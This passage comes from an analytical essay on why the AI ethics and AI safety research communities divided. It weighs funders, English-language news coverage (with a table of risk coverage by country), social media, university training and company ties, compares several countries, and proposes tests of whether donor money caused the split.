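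New funding may also blur the division. Coefficient Giving is offering $10 million to $30 million for work on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The largest safety funder is therefore paying for research on people in poor countries, a subject that many ethics researchers accuse the safety field of ignoring. The money comes from a health programme rather than a safety programme, so the two subjects may still have different staff.

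### News coverage and social media

English-language news coverage is another possible cause. Journalists like a conflict, and a story that sets the risk of extinction against discrimination is easy to tell. If coverage created the division, it should be deepest where newspapers write most about human extinction.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 news articles that reported negative effects of AI, from outlets in 27 countries. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles and discrimination in 13.0%. European outlets were among those that mentioned existential risk most, in 9.0% of their articles. North American outlets mentioned it less often than European ones, and African outlets mentioned it least. If news coverage of existential risk were enough to divide AI ethics from AI safety, the division should be stronger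 in Europe than in North America.

This comparison is weak evidence about Germany or France, because the study covered only articles in English. Britain may well account for much of the European sample. The classification was also rough. GPT-4o, the model that sorted the articles, scored only 0.60 against human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the researchers kept just the six categories where it found at least 70% of the examples.

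The same team's second study used a different list of risks and fewer countries, and agreement between the model and people was much higher (0.90). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports what share of each country's articles mentioned each type of risk.

| Country | Discrimination and toxic content | Malicious use | Economic, social and environmental harm |
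|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.2% | 31.1% | 37.3% |
| Britain | 21.2% | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Australia | 20.5% | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| South Africa | 24.2% | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| India | 15.5% | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| Israel | 25.9% | 34.9% | 25.1% |

American and British newspapers rank in the middle of the six countries for coverage of discrimination, and newspapers in all six publish many stories about both discrimination and misuse. Loss of control is harder to compare, because the study puts dangerous capabilities in the same category as ordinary technical failures. The researchers could read only the articles that were free online, about 17.5% of those they had selected.

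Within the United States, the bigger contrast is partisan. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets. But right-wing outlets often meant bias against conservatives, or an image generator that showed America's founders as people of colour, while left-wing outlets meant racial bias in mortgages and policing. When they wrote about unsafe systems, right-wing outlets tended to describe extinction, while left-wing outlets tended to describe chatbots with weak safeguards. This partly resembles the division between AI safety and AI ethics, but many people in both fields would not expect to be sorted by party.

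German coverage has a different emphasis, on the economy and especially gains in efficiency, and gives more space to AI's opportunities than to its risks. These findings come from *MeMo:KI*, a project at CAIS, a German centre for internet research, which has analysed articles on AI in the country's 34 most widely read news outlets every month since 2021. This emphasis has probably left less room for a quarrel about risk to grow. The analysis can't show whether the outlets ignored a quarrel among German researchers or had none to report.

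There is little evidence on media coverage in languages other than English. Allaham and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that most studies dealt with rich countries such as the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and that few looked specifically at risks. A comparison of French, Spanish and Chinese coverage would help, especially if it recorded whether journalists present the two fields as opponents.

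Social media is a more plausible cause of open hostility than newspapers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how hasty blog posts and shallow exchanges online harden disagreements, put off newcomers and push out people with mixed or uncertain views. But anyone who reads English can join in, and researchers in Nairobi, Delhi and Stockholm can see the same insults as researchers in Boston. If these exchanges were enough to create camps, camps should exist in many more places.

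### Conferences, online communities and AI companies

Universities could have separated the two fields by giving them different departments and conferences. The two main ethics conferences began in 2018, which gave ethics researchers somewhere to meet without safety researchers. But ethics venues account for only 2.5% of the papers Silva collected, and most ethics papers appeared at the large technical conferences the two fields share. Separate conferences may have strengthened the division, but most authors in both fields could have met at the same events.

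University departments may matter more. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, subjects in which students learn to ask who benefits from a technology. Machine learning students learn to define a goal and measure whether a system reaches it. Students from the two backgrounds could disagree about the same loan program before either had heard of effective altruism. If this explanation is right, the division should appear in any country that teaches these subjects separately, as most do. But Jiang found that Chinese social scientists write about uncontrollable AI in papers on ethics, so different training doesn't have to lead to separate camps.

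AI safety researchers often discuss new work on the online forums LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's ideas were influential from the start, and the Effective Altruism Forum. A closed group who read the same posts could easily come to see outsiders as uninformed, although the safety groups in Kenya and South Africa grew out of the same community and work with people from AI ethics. The community is also hard to separate from its funders. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of effective altruism, and another safety fund began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

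Safety researchers' ties to the leading AI companies are a more specific source of distrust between the two fields. Many safety researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, while many ethics researchers regard those companies as the main problem. The European AI & Society Fund wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had "supercharged its valuation" while warning that its own Mythos model was dangerous. The OpenAI Foundation's new grants will probably add to the distrust, since the foundation owns part of OpenAI, whose models its grantees may study.

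If AI companies caused the division, it should be strongest around San Francisco and London, as it seems to be. China also has leading AI companies, and staff from several of them contribute to safety research, yet it has no visible feud. Limits on independent advocacy there could explain why, so China isn't a decisive counterexample.

### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia could help to separate the effect of language from that of the other causes. Both have English-language media, and their citizens answered YouGov's survey similarly to Americans and Britons. If language and news are enough to cause the division, both countries should have rival camps. If the division depends on donors or on the largest AI companies, it should be weaker there.

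Australian newspapers meet the first condition, because their coverage of discrimination and misuse is almost the same as Britain's. It is much less clear whether Australian researchers form camps. Ben Kereopa-Yorke's mixed remarks at the Brookings panel are poor evidence of two organised sides.

In Canada, AI ethics and AI safety both have ties to Montreal. The Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for the responsible development of AI, dates from 2018, and Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, is based in the city. A researcher would still have to find out whether the declaration's supporters joined Bengio's later work, ignored it or opposed it.

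Montreal is mostly French-speaking, so language could explain the peaceful relations there. Toronto would be a better comparison, because it has a strong AI research community and is mostly English-speaking. Canada's publicly funded International Development Research Centre supports both AI ethics and AI safety in Africa, which an organisation loyal to one camp would be unlikely to do.

### Whether donors followed an existing disagreement

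The best objection to the donor explanation is that the ideas came before the money. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about superintelligence long before Coefficient Giving spent $400 million a year on AI safety, and scholars criticised biased technology before Ford or MacArthur took an interest in AI. Leclerc accepts that the distance between the two groups of authors is partly intellectual. Moskovitz and Tallinn may have funded people whose arguments had already convinced them.

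This reply convincingly explains where the disagreement came from, but not why it led to separate organisations. Philosophers disagree about free will without forming separate institutes for each side. Most likely, donors chose between the two sets of ideas, and their money let each side hire, train and publish without the other. Media attention probably made the split more bitter. If so, a country could have the same disagreement as America without forming separate camps, which is roughly what happened in the Commission's expert group.

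Evidence about individual researchers could test whether funding caused the division or followed it. If funding followed the division, researchers should already have co-written papers with only one side before their first grant, and the grant should change little. If funding caused it, they should stop working with the other side after receiving a grant. The best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one, because they should have had similar opinions beforehand.

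The collapse of Bankman-Fried's company FTX in November 2022 offers another test, because it suddenly ended a large source of safety funding for reasons unrelated to anybody's views on AI. Researchers who lost expected grants could be compared with safety researchers whose donors were unaffected. If those who lost grants then co-wrote more often with people in AI ethics, the donors had been helping to keep the fields apart.
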